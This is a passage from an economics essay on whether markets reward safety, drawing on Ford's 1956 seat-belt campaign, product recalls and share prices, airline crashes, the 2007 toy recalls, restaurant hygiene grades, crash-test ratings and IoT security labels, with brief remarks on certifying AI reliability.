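A month after the launch, almost 60% of car owners in a national survey knew what the package was for and connected it with Ford. At the Chicago car show, 31% of visitors who wanted a Ford gave safety as their major reason, but this figure may overstate their interest in safety. John Crawford, an advertising researcher who was at the show, told Gringhuis that visitors had kicked tyres and admired the styling until interviewers asked them what was most important about the new cars. Crawford suspected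 that they then said "safety" because it seemed the right answer. Among people who bought a 1956 Ford, 14% named safety as their most important reason.

Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because customers had to pay. In a press release, Ford compared them with first-year orders for other options:

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
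| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | One in seven |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The comparison overstates demand for the safety features, since an automatic transmission cost far more than $16. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2%. Shortages may have reduced orders, though. McNamara testified that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month, and that its dealers ran short. Ford's advertising may also have increased demand, since only 5% to 7% of buyers across the industry ordered belts. Even so, at least six in seven Ford buyers went without belts.

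### General Motors and the retreat

General Motors (GM), which sold about half of all new American cars, opposed the campaign for seat belts. It declined to help pay for Cornell's accident research, to which Ford and Chrysler contributed $600,000. An industry committee chaired by GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, concluded that manufacturers should not offer belts, even as an option. The committee relied in part on an experiment in which drugged dogs fell in a cage while wearing window-washers' belts across their stomachs. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never released it.

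According to Ronan, GM feared that talk of accidents would make driving seem less fun and reduce sales of all cars. GM had more reason to fear this than any other carmaker, because it would bear about half of the loss if safety advertising shrank the whole market, while Ford would gain most from any customers who switched to a safer make.

GM nevertheless copied Ford. It had said it would not offer belts, but by late 1955 it was selling them as an option. It advertised its safety testing, and Chevrolet, its largest brand, claimed that a 225-horsepower engine gave drivers "extra seconds of safety". By the 1957 model year, GM cars had recessed steering-wheel hubs and Chryslers had padded instrument panels. Customers who cared about safety therefore had less reason to choose a Ford.

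Chevrolet pulled further ahead of Ford from late December 1955. In late January, Ford's top managers ordered less emphasis on safety, and by late summer its advertisements no longer mentioned the subject. Ford executives attributed the change to falling sales. Ralph Nader, the lawyer who later campaigned for car safety, said instead that a GM executive had complained to Ford's head of sales, and that others had put pressure on former GM managers who now held senior posts at Ford. Ronan repeats this story but relies on Nader and two doctoral dissertations for it.

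Ford kept the safety equipment after it changed the advertising. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, traces the Lifeguard name and features through at least the 1959 models. Ronan writes that Ford added no new safety features in 1957, but Weingroff lists several, including stronger door locks and recessed instrument-panel knobs.

### Did the campaign cost Ford sales?

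Ford's factory car sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Yet the writer Robert Lacey, whom Weingroff quotes, called the safety campaign "a disaster" and noted that Chevrolet's sales lead over Ford grew by nearly 300%.

These figures are compatible. Gringhuis reproduces a 1966 summary by Ford's market researchers, which says that Chevrolet gained 2.8 percentage points of the market in the 1956 model year. Three other GM brands, Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac, lost a total of 2.7 points, and the Ford car's share barely changed. If Chevrolet had started one point ahead of Ford, a gain of 2.8 points would have increased its lead by 280% without any fall in Ford's share.

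Ford's sales did not collapse, but they might have been higher with different advertising. Chevrolet had new styling and a popular new V-8 engine, while the Ford looked much like the previous year's car. Some historians think that McNamara promoted safety partly because he had no new styling to promote. If so, a simple comparison with Chevrolet makes the safety campaign look worse than it was. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, but they could not know how many Ford would have sold without it. Ford's market share rose from about 27% in February to about 28.5% by the end of the model year, after the safety advertising had stopped, but that increase is small and could have many causes.

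Lacey thought the campaign had frightened buyers, who concluded that a car with so much safety equipment must be likely to crash. Ford's summary gives this idea little support, since a third of car owners considered the Ford safer than a Chevrolet or a Plymouth. Gringhuis offers a more plausible explanation, that buyers cared about safety but cared more about styling and power. The same customer could pay $16 for padding and still choose between cars by their looks. If Ford made a mistake, it was to give safety too much space in its advertising.

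The industry drew a broader lesson, which people summed up as "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars". Ronan blames Ford's retreat for delaying the adoption of belts by ten years and causing 200,000 unnecessary deaths. He gets the death toll by multiplying Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives a year by ten, which assumes that every driver would otherwise have had belts and worn them from the start.

### Belts that broke

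Even customers who wanted seat belts could not easily buy good ones. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a non-profit organisation that tests products, bought 39 brands from shops and suppliers and ran them through tests designed by a Cornell laboratory. Two-thirds failed. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets gave way. The failures included belts that buyers could order with a new Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker or Packard.

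Only three of the 39 brands had buckles that did not open properly, a fault customers could find in the shop. They could not tell whether the stitching would hold without a laboratory test or a crash. Price did not identify the acceptable belts either, because they cost about $10 on average and most of the brands tested cost between $7 and $11. Suppose a sound belt was worth $30 to a driver and a weak one nothing. A brand picked at random would then be worth only $10 on average, about what it cost. As in Akerlof's market for used cars, the bad products reduced what a sensible buyer would pay for the good ones.

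A common standard for seat belts would have helped. Manufacturers, insurers and safety groups began work on one in November 1954, but the car makers' association, which GM dominated, called the effort premature, and the standards body dropped it. A society of automotive engineers published recommendations a year later. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors sold belts that met the government's standard for aircraft, but other companies could sell weaker ones.

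### The law of 1966

Doctors had urged car makers to fit seat belts since the early 1950s, and in November 1955 a delegate to the American Medical Association proposed federal safety standards. Congress acted a decade later, after Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused the industry of putting style before safety. GM hired a detective to look into Nader's private life, and the resulting scandal helped the campaign for federal standards. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966.

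The Transportation Research Board's *Shopping for Safety* lists belts, collapsible steering columns, safer windshields and airbags among the features that federal standards later required. Such a requirement removes the risk of going first, because every maker has to bear the cost and none can undercut the others by leaving the equipment out. It also makes selling a car with a weak belt illegal, where previously the customer bore the risk alone. Customers who would have declined the equipment have to pay for it too. Gringhuis reports that car prices rose by about $60 when manufacturers made several optional safety features standard on their 1966 models.

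The Henry Ford's *Buckling Up*, a museum account, says that most Americans refused to use seat belts even after they became standard in the mid-1960s. The Transportation Research Board notes that the rate of road deaths later fell by 70%, but that nobody can determine how much of the fall was due to the safety standards.

Used-car prices give some idea of whether buyers valued the equipment the law required. A rule that makes new cars more expensive sends some customers to the used-car market and raises prices there. The increase should be smaller if the rule also makes new cars more attractive. Dunham (1997), in *Are Automobile Safety Regulations Worth the Price*, found that new emission rules raised used-car prices more than new safety rules did. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people, so it gave buyers less reason to prefer a new car. Buyers therefore seem to have placed at least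 some value on the safety equipment.

Airbags divided buyers, as seat belts had. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2012) compared prices of used cars from before and after each model gained airbags. It estimated how much buyers pay in total for each death they expect to prevent, so a buyer who pays $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death values a life at $7 million. The estimate for the median buyer was between $7 million and $13 million, which is imprecise and high for such studies. But a sizeable share of buyers would have paid to avoid airbags, probably because they distrusted them.

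### Volvo and Cirrus

By the 1990s, safety had become a selling point for some manufacturers. Boulding and Purohit (1996), in *The Price of Safety*, used car prices to estimate what buyers paid for airbags and antilock brakes, and found that buyers behaved as if they were paying for a lower chance of death. Polinsky and Shavell cite the study for its finding that Volvo could charge one of the highest premiums for its cars, which they attribute to good crash-test results and safety features that other makers lacked.

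The premium may also reflect comfort, durability or prestige, and it isn't all profit, because safer cars cost more to design and build. Still, few companies have become so well known for safety. In a poll that Polinsky and Shavell mention, 77% of respondents considered Volvo the safest make, a reputation buyers could rely on without understanding crumple zones.

Survey and pricing evidence also suggests that car buyers were willing to pay for safety. Insurance Journal's *IRC Survey Points to Auto Safety as Major Factor* (2002) reports that the share of recent US car buyers who called safety important to their choice rose from 78% in 1999 to 90% in 2002. Calling safety important doesn't require paying for it, but manufacturers have also been able to charge for new safety features. Consumer Reports' *A High Price on Safety* looked at 15 top-selling 2020 models and found that blind-spot warning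 was standard on only three. Buyers of the others often had to choose a more expensive version or a luxury package to get it.

Cirrus, which makes small planes with parachutes, sells well, but only some of its buyers chose the plane for the parachute. Aviation Week's *20/Twenty* reports that Cirrus shipped 439 planes of its SR22 series in 2022, against 151 for the Cessna Skyhawk. AVweb's *Did The Parachute Beget Cirrus Hate?* reports mixed answers from owners asked whether the parachute had decided their purchase, as in a similar survey ten years earlier. For some it was the main reason, often because a spouse liked the idea, and for others it did not matter at all. The article credits the company's success to performance, service, timing and luck as well as perceived safety. Because this evidence concerns sales, it doesn't show how much extra buyers would pay for a parachute.

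The parachute also did not guarantee a good safety record. In 2012 Cirrus planes had 1.6 fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours. The rate later fell to about 0.78, roughly the average for private flying, after owners and the company improved training on when to use the parachute. So Cirrus led the market for years with planes that seem to have been more dangerous than average. The parachute itself works well. Air & Space Magazine's *Those Parachutes for Small Airplanes Really Do Save Lives* describes a university study in which the odds of a death were 13 times lower when the pilot deployed it. But buyers could not know in advance how well they would use it.

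### How belts became something buyers expect

In Kano's model, a feature usually delights customers before they come to expect it, but most car buyers came to expect seat belts without first being delighted by them. In 1949 most Nash owners ignored or disliked their belts. By 1956, crash research and Ford's advertising had persuaded perhaps one Ford buyer in seven to order them. Manufacturers' decisions and legal requirements then led to belts in every new car before most drivers were willing to wear them. People came to expect belts because every new car had them, and only later because they valued them.

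Once every new car had seat belts, no manufacturer could win customers by offering them. Manufacturers competed instead on equipment that only some cars had, such as airbags and antilock brakes, and crash-test ratings later made it easier to compare whole cars. When the law required airbags as well, manufacturers had to compete on newer features, such as blind-spot warnings. At any one time, buyers have therefore taken some safety features for granted while paying extra for others. They can't judge the stitching of a seat belt, but they no longer have to, because federal standards apply to every belt in a new car.

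## How severely, and for how long, do customers punish unsafe products?

Customers who take safety for granted can react sharply when a product proves unsafe. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated Tylenol capsules, and Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Polinsky and Shavell collected this case and others like it, mostly from press reports.

| Product | What customers learned | Fall |
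|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1982 | Contaminated capsules killed seven people | Market share from 35% to 5% |
| Odwalla juices, 1996 | Bacteria killed one person and made sixty ill | Sales down 90% |
| Audi cars, mid-1980s | Cars reportedly accelerated by themselves | US sales down 69% |
| Suzuki Samurai, 1988 | A magazine called the car unsafe to drive | Sales down 63% |
| Firestone tyres, 2000 | The company recalled tyres | Worldwide sales down 50% |
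| Perrier water in Britain, 1990 | The water contained benzene | Market share from 32% to 17% |
| Gerber baby food, 1986 | Some jars of peaches contained glass | Market share from 72% to 52% |
| Mattel toys, 2007 | Some toys contained lead | Sales down 19% |

Tylenol recovered quickly. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons for free Tylenol. By Christmas, less than three months after the deaths, the brand's market share had climbed back to 24%. Customers had a good reason to come back, because someone had poisoned the capsules after they left the factory, and the new packaging addressed that danger.

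Customers punished Audi for longer. Its US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988, and early in 1989 a US study attributed the sudden acceleration to driver error. The cars may never have had a mechanical fault, so customers can punish a careful firm too.

False alarms weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a scandal costs a carmaker $100 million, and a careless maker has a 5% chance of one each year. If careful makers never had scandals, care would save $5 million a year in expected penalties. If false alarms give careful makers a 2% chance of a scandal each year, care saves only $3 million.

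### Measuring the penalty with share prices

Sales figures for a single product don't include the costs of lawsuits, repairs or any damage to the firm's other products. Economists therefore often study share prices, which reflect how large investors expect these costs to be. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) explains the usual method, the event study.

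Researchers first estimate how a firm's shares normally move with the market. Suppose the shares rise or fall by 1.2% whenever the market moves by 1%. On the day of a recall, the market rises by 1%, so the shares should gain 1.2%, but they fall by 4.8%. The difference, −6%, is the abnormal return. For a firm worth $2 billion, that is a loss of $120 million. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked or investors reacted slowly, and then average over many recalls so that unrelated news roughly cancels out.

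The method measures only the part of a recall's cost that investors did not expect. If a recall costs a firm K and investors had already given it a probability p, the firm's market value falls by (1 − p)K when the news arrives. For a $100 million recall with a 10% probability, the drop is $90 million. The method therefore understates the cost of recalls in industries where they are common.

### What recalls cost shareholders

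The best-known study of this kind, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), covers 32 drug recalls between 1974 and 1982. In the two weeks around the first news of a recall, the firm's shares lost an average of 6.1% relative to the market, and they did not recover over the next 50 trading days. The loss was about twelve times the direct cost of the recall, such as the value of the destroyed inventory. It was larger when the *Wall Street Journal* covered the recall (6.4%, compared with 3.8% without coverage), and it reached 12.2% when the product left the market indefinitely.

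Johnson & Johnson's shares fell by almost 16% after the Tylenol deaths, losing over $1 billion in value. The direct cost was about $100 million, half of which went to new packaging, extra advertising and other efforts to win customers back.

For cars, Jarrell and Peltzman studied 116 large recalls by GM, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The company lost an average of 1.6% of its value, or about $200 for each recalled car in 1981 prices. GM disclosed that it spent about $35 a car on its 1982 recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman attributed much of the gap, for both drugs and cars, to lost goodwill, but they admitted they could not explain it.

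Customers' reactions do not seem large enough to explain how much shareholders lose when cars are recalled. Jarrell and Peltzman cite research in which sales of a recalled line of cars fell by about 5% in the month of the announcement, with no sign of a longer effect. They put the lost profit at under $2 million, whereas the average recall cost shareholders $141 million.

Recalls also lowered rivals' share prices, which is just as puzzling because one would expect customers to switch to competitors. Shares in about fifty other drug companies lost an average of 1.2%, and shares in the two carmakers without a recall lost 1%. All of the carmakers' loss came from recalls after 1974.

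### Challenges to the recall results

Gerard Butters, an FTC economist who commented on the study, suspected that investors had overreacted. He thought a recall might move demand from one company to another, but not that it would greatly reduce demand for a whole industry's products. If every drug recall in the sample had permanently cut the industry's value by 1%, anyone who held the shares throughout would have lost over a quarter of their investment. He also pointed out that an expensive recall does not make a defect expensive if regulators order recalls unpredictably. Since every recall in the study happened under federal regulation, investors may have feared tighter rules more than angry customers.

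Investors may also have understood the costs better than the researchers did. The drug sample included the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to some users' deaths. Jarrell and Peltzman projected that the withdrawal and the lawsuits would cost its maker, A. H. Robins, less than a third of the $150 million its shareholders had lost. The lawsuits drove Robins into bankruptcy in 1985, so the projection was far too low.

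*Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, a study of changes to drug labels, offers another possible explanation. Companies lost between $569 million and $882 million in value on average, but the drugs lost only $186 million in sales over their remaining patent life. The study attributes the rest to a decline in future innovation. If so, much of what looks like lost goodwill would be unrelated to customers' trust.

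Later studies differ widely on how recalls affect share prices. According to Freedman and colleagues, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) re-examined the question and found no significant fall, unlike the other recall studies they list. *Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) reports average losses from 0.24% to 17.36%, the largest from a study of the Firestone recall. Some studies found no significant effect, and one found a gain of 6%. Nobody has combined the results in a meta-analysis, so an average loss for "a recall" would mean little.

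Even a substantial penalty may be too small to make firms take enough care. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic used recalls and share prices to estimate a model in which a defect reveals that a firm made little effort. The firm's price and value drop after a recall and then rise steadily until the next one. Reputation accounts for 8.3% of the average firm's value in this model, but welfare is only 26% of what it would be if firms always made the right effort.

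### Why a plane crash costs an airline so little

Passengers soon return after a plane crash, even though crashes get enormous publicity and people dread them more than most risks. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* summarises two studies of demand. After US crashes between 1960 and 1985, the airline involved lost 10% to 15% of one month's passengers in total, or about 1% of a year's. After crashes in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, the airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost 5%. These figures may understate the reaction, because an airline may have to cut fares after a crash to fill its planes.

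Savage thinks passengers can recognise a notoriously dangerous airline, and some such airlines have had to shrink or close. Passengers find it much harder to rank the others by safety. An individual airline rarely has a crash, and when it does, the cause is often so unusual that passengers can't tell whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck.

Investors do seem to consider whether an airline caused a crash. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that share prices fell significantly only after crashes that were the airline's fault. This penalty is better targeted than Audi's, because an airline can avoid it by being careful. But Savage counts the study among those suggesting that crashes have a limited long-term effect on share prices.

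More recent figures also show little lasting fear of flying. Insurance Journal's *Near Misses, Fatal Crashes Force Airlines to Confront Worried Fliers* (2025) reports that, after a series of accidents in the United States, officials still expected 4.9% more passengers at airport security in the first three weeks of March than a year earlier. This total can't show whether travellers avoided particular airlines. Travellers may also have judged the risk well, because flying remained very safe.

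Airlines also find it hard to punish a plane manufacturer. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, killing 346 people. *Too Big to Fly?*, a critical account of the US airline industry, explains that a single faulty sensor could make the plane's software push its nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the model, but in June 2019, while it was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200.

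An airline that wants a jet of this size in large numbers can choose only between Boeing and Airbus. If it chooses Airbus, it may have to wait years for delivery and retrain its pilots and mechanics. It can use a scandal to demand a discount from Boeing, so part of Boeing's penalty may be lower prices instead of lost orders. Passengers have even less influence, because the airline decides which plane to use. Savage notes that passengers have shunned particular models in the past, but they can do this only if they know which model they will be flying on.

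### The toy recalls of 2007

Toy buyers can switch manufacturers more easily than airlines can. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls involved lead, and almost all of the toys came from China. Freedman and colleagues used purchase records from a large consumer panel to follow monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. They compared Christmas sales across years for manufacturers with and without recalls, and for types of toy with and without recalls.

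When a manufacturer had recalled a type of toy, its Christmas sales of that type were about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. This was in addition to a general decline, since manufacturers without any recalls sold about 25% less than in 2005. The general decline may have had other causes, including a weaker economy, but book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose by about 43%.

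After a recall, customers did not avoid the manufacturer's other types of toy. Mattel had twelve recalls, but its Christmas sales, adjusted for sales early in the year, fell by 18% from 2006, while the whole market's fell by 25%. Mattel sold many kinds of toy, so parents who avoided one kind could buy another from the same company, perhaps without knowing it. RC2 depended heavily on toy vehicles, so it lacked this protection.

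Two toy recalls suggest that customers also avoid other companies' products when they resemble the recalled ones. After RC2 recalled wooden trains from the *Thomas & Friends* range, its sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%. The products were similar, so parents may have confused them or suspected them all. After Mattel recalled figures of Dora the Explorer, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53%, but other companies sold over 40% more Dora products of different kinds. Parents who wanted Dora products apparently bought kinds they thought were safe.

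Recalls that got fewer than ten newspaper stories had no detectable effect on sales, while those with more than a hundred reduced sales of the affected type of product by about 35%. But all of the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the 35% estimate may partly reflect something particular to that company.

In a poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. But toys made elsewhere had less than 5% of the market, and their share did not rise. Parents who wanted to avoid Chinese toys would have found few alternatives in the shops.

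Share prices also fell, but gradually. The average toy recall in 2007 lowered the company's share price by 0.4% over three days, too little to distinguish from chance. Between late May and the end of the year, shares fell 26% at toy companies with recalls and 8% at those without. Freedman and colleagues conclude that investors slowly came to see a problem with the whole industry. The sales data stop in December 2007, so they don't show how long parents stayed away.

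### The bias in famous cases

The Tylenol and Audi cases became famous because sales collapsed. Product failures that customers ignore seldom make the news, so anyone who judges the usual penalty from famous cases is using a sample selected for large penalties. Jarrell and Peltzman's drug sample has a milder form of the same bias because they deliberately chose large or hazardous recalls. More than half of those recalls belonged to the regulator's most serious class, which made up less than 2% of over 3,000 drug citations between 1973 and 1978.

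Recall studies also cover only faults that somebody has found, so they help to estimate the reputation penalty L but not d, the chance that customers trace a failure to the firm. If a company would lose 6% of its value in a recall but expects only one fault in ten to become public, its expected loss is 0.6% of its value per fault.

Toys illustrate how much d can vary. A parent may discover a choking hazard when a child plays with the toy. Lead harms a child's development over years, and only a test can connect it to a particular toy. Airline crashes are rare, and Savage points out that an airline that cuts back on maintenance saves money immediately but may not have visibly more crashes for several years. In the meantime it can charge the same fares as its careful rivals.

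Firms can also lower d themselves, and a heavier penalty gives them more reason to. Kim (2023), in *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, found that after reports of harm, drug companies under more pressure from the stock market took significantly longer than other companies to recall a drug, even when both were working on the same drug. Fear of bad news may therefore make a company careful before it sells a product but slow to act once something has gone wrong.

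### When the whole industry pays

If customers blame a whole industry for one firm's failure, that firm bears only part of the penalty. Suppose a failure would cost an industry of five equal firms $100 million in profit. A firm that would otherwise be certain to have such a failure would spend up to $100 million to prevent it if the firm bore the whole loss, but only up to $20 million if all five shared the loss equally.

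Butters's rough figures suggest that competitors can bear much of the loss. For every dollar of direct cost in a drug recall, the company's shareholders lost about $12 and its competitors' shareholders together lost perhaps $25 to $50. The company responsible therefore bore between a fifth and a third of the total. In car recalls, it lost about $200 per recalled vehicle and each of its two rivals lost about $150, so its share was 40%. The responsible firm's losses are still large compared with the direct costs, and it may have ample reason to avoid them, but less than if it bore the whole loss.

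A shared penalty also takes away the reward for being safer than one's rivals. A careful firm's profit rises when customers switch to it from a careless rival, but falls when they leave the market altogether. Lynch, Miller and colleagues saw this in laboratory markets where sellers chose the quality of their goods. When some sellers cheated, buyers became suspicious of all of them, and even sellers who still delivered good quality could lose sales. Newcomers could profit from trust that other sellers had paid to build.

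Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, in *Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on Firms and Their Competitors*, found that shareholders lost less when many companies withdrew the same type of drug. A firm that neglects safety in the same way as its competitors may therefore expect a lighter penalty than one that does so alone.

Firms that suffer from each other's failures have a reason to work together to prevent them, and Jarrell and Peltzman suggested that industries might cooperate more on design and inspection. After a series of fatal crashes in the mid-1990s, US airlines, regulators and pilots' unions set up voluntary programmes to report incidents and share the data, with no punishment for the mistakes they uncovered, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Econlib. The same shared interest can also lead firms to keep quiet, as GM preferred to do about accidents in the 1950s. GM later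 lost more of its value from its rivals' recalls (1.6% on average) than from its own (1%).

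## Do ratings, labels and certificates make safety something firms compete on?

Customers learn about safety from recalls and crashes only after something has gone wrong. They can check a published grade before they buy, and a firm with a better grade than its rivals has a reason to talk about safety. Buyers who assume that every AI assistant keeps files private may start to compare assistants once they see that one has an A and another a C. In Kano's terms, privacy would then change from a must-be attribute to a performance attribute. For buyers who already cared about privacy but could not judge it, the grade would turn a credence quality into one they can look up.

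A grade can make firms compete on safety only if it measures something that matters to buyers and they understand it when they choose. The assessor must also be able to give a bad grade without losing income. Products must receive different grades, because an A that every assistant has gives buyers no reason to prefer one over another. Even a grade that meets these conditions does little to reduce harm to third parties unless buyers care about strangers.

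*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) examines how much the effect of a certificate depends on buyers understanding it. In its model, two firms each choose whether to sell a reliable AI model or a less reliable one that is faster and cheaper to run. A firm with the reliable model can buy a certificate, which is always truthful, but only some users understand it. The rest notice only price and speed.

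Suppose that reliability is worth $12 to each user, that the slower speed bothers each user by $2, and that the reliable model costs $1 more per user to run. Switching then creates a net $9 of value per user. The firm gains from the switch only if more than a quarter of users understand the certificate, because $12 times the share who understand it must exceed the $3 lost to slower speed and higher running costs. With a moderate degree of brand loyalty, the firm's profit per potential customer rises from $5 to $8.45 if everyone understands and to $6.05 if half do, but stays at $5 if a quarter do. That gain has to cover the cost of developing the reliable model. Zhang and colleagues find a range of development costs at which both firms sell the unreliable model, although users and firms together would be better off if one firm switched.

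### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants a card after each inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants had been inspected for years without having to show customers the results. Now they had to display the card in the window, at once in some cities and months later in others.

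Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspections of 13,544 restaurants with their tax records from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors came at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their hygiene grade cards served as a comparison for those that already had them. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when it became cleaner or dirtier. Once restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with average revenue, $260,000 a year, an A was worth nearly $15,000.

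So customers rewarded hygiene once they could see it. The study doesn't show whether they had always worried about it or took it for granted until the television report, but the card would help in either case.

The reward depended on crossing a grade cut-off. An average restaurant that improved from 89 to 90 gained about $13,000 a year, while one that improved from 90 to 100 kept the same A card and gained nothing. In effect, the county had raised the minimum safety standard to 90. By the end of 1998 about 70% of restaurants scored above that, so an A no longer distinguished restaurants very well.

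The average score rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, but changes in the scoring rules account for roughly ten of those points. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to mandatory cards. That smaller rise could mean that restaurants became cleaner, or that inspectors became reluctant to give a B to a restaurant that narrowly missed an A. To rule out leniency alone as the explanation, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which had fallen by 20%.

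### The dispute over illness

Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited that figure in 61% of the debates the researchers identified. They had planned to build on the finding in their own trial in Seattle. Instead, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, where the original study had used five years, and concluded that the data do not support the finding.

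Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in about 1994. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had no such outbreak to recover from. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties and found nearly the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading. They also found that the original calculation let food-related and other digestive illnesses follow different trends in Los Angeles but not elsewhere. Once they corrected this, the effect disappeared.

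In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The second comparison matters most because the outbreak was in Southern California.

The cards may still have prevented some illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks cause most admissions, so a sound design could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers rewarded an A still stands. But without the hospital data, it is less clear how much of the rise in scores reflected better hygiene. The grades may have changed where people ate without doing much for their safety.

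### Optional grades and better displays

Where restaurants could choose whether to display the card, scores rose by 3.25 points, not much less than where display was compulsory. This is consistent with the theory of unraveling, in which good firms disclose their quality and customers become suspicious of firms that don't, but it may also be that many owners expected display to become compulsory. Maricopa County, Arizona, made grades voluntary in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections there led to a grade being posted online. Among restaurants that earned an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it. The researchers think the best explanation is that some good restaurants withheld the grade to show that they did not need it.

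A grade's effect also depends on how it reaches the buyer. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, which already collected hygiene scores. Posting the scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get another.

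### Crash-test stars

The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s and has summarised them as ratings of one to five stars since the 1994 models. Its frontal test ran at 35 miles an hour, five more than the legal standard required, so the stars measured performance beyond the legal minimum. In the original version, five stars meant a chance of serious injury of 10% or less and four stars meant 11% to 20%, so one four-star car could carry almost twice the risk of another.

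European makers quickly changed their designs after a similar programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997. Within months a Volvo earned four stars, though some makers had complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so. The Rover 100, a small British car, received one star, and its sales collapsed before Rover withdrew it. This extreme case is a poor guide to the usual effect, because the design dated from 1980 and was already near the end of its life.

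By the mid-2000s nearly every new model earned four or five stars in the American frontal crash test, so buyers learned little from the ratings. The government made high ratings harder to earn, starting with the 2011 models. A rating improves safety when it pushes every maker up to the top grade, but after that it gives them no reason to go further until the assessor raises the standard.

Makers may also improve only what the assessor measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Of the first eleven cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the top two ratings. Makers strengthened their cars, and good ratings became common. The institute then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had protected the driver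 well. Only one protected the passenger well, and some makers had visibly reinforced only the driver's side. The institute began rating the passenger's side too, and makers had to improve it.

The ratings still reflect real differences in safety. In the institute's own studies of real crashes, drivers of cars with a good side-impact rating were about 70% less likely to die when another vehicle hit the driver's side than drivers of cars with a poor rating. Insurers also have an unusual reason to want honest ratings, because they pay for the injuries. There is no comparable record of accidents to check AI ratings against.

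### Security labels on connected devices

Internet-connected cameras, speakers and light bulbs are closer to AI assistants, because buyers cannot see whether a device is secure and may never learn that someone has broken into it. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) tested whether a security label would change what people pay. They asked about 3,000 people in the UK to choose between imaginary products such as smart televisions and security cameras. The label influenced their choices roughly as much as extra functions did.

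*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini et al., 2023) went beyond hypothetical choices with an experiment in which 180 participants did best by stating their true willingness to pay. They offered significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. They placed the most value on removing identifying details from data stored in the cloud, and the least on replacing a simple password with a multi-step login, mainly because such logins are a nuisance. Some safety features earn less in the market because customers notice the inconvenience daily but rarely notice the benefit.

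Both experiments showed people the label and asked them to choose. In a shop, the price, the brand and everything else on the box can draw buyers' attention away from the label.

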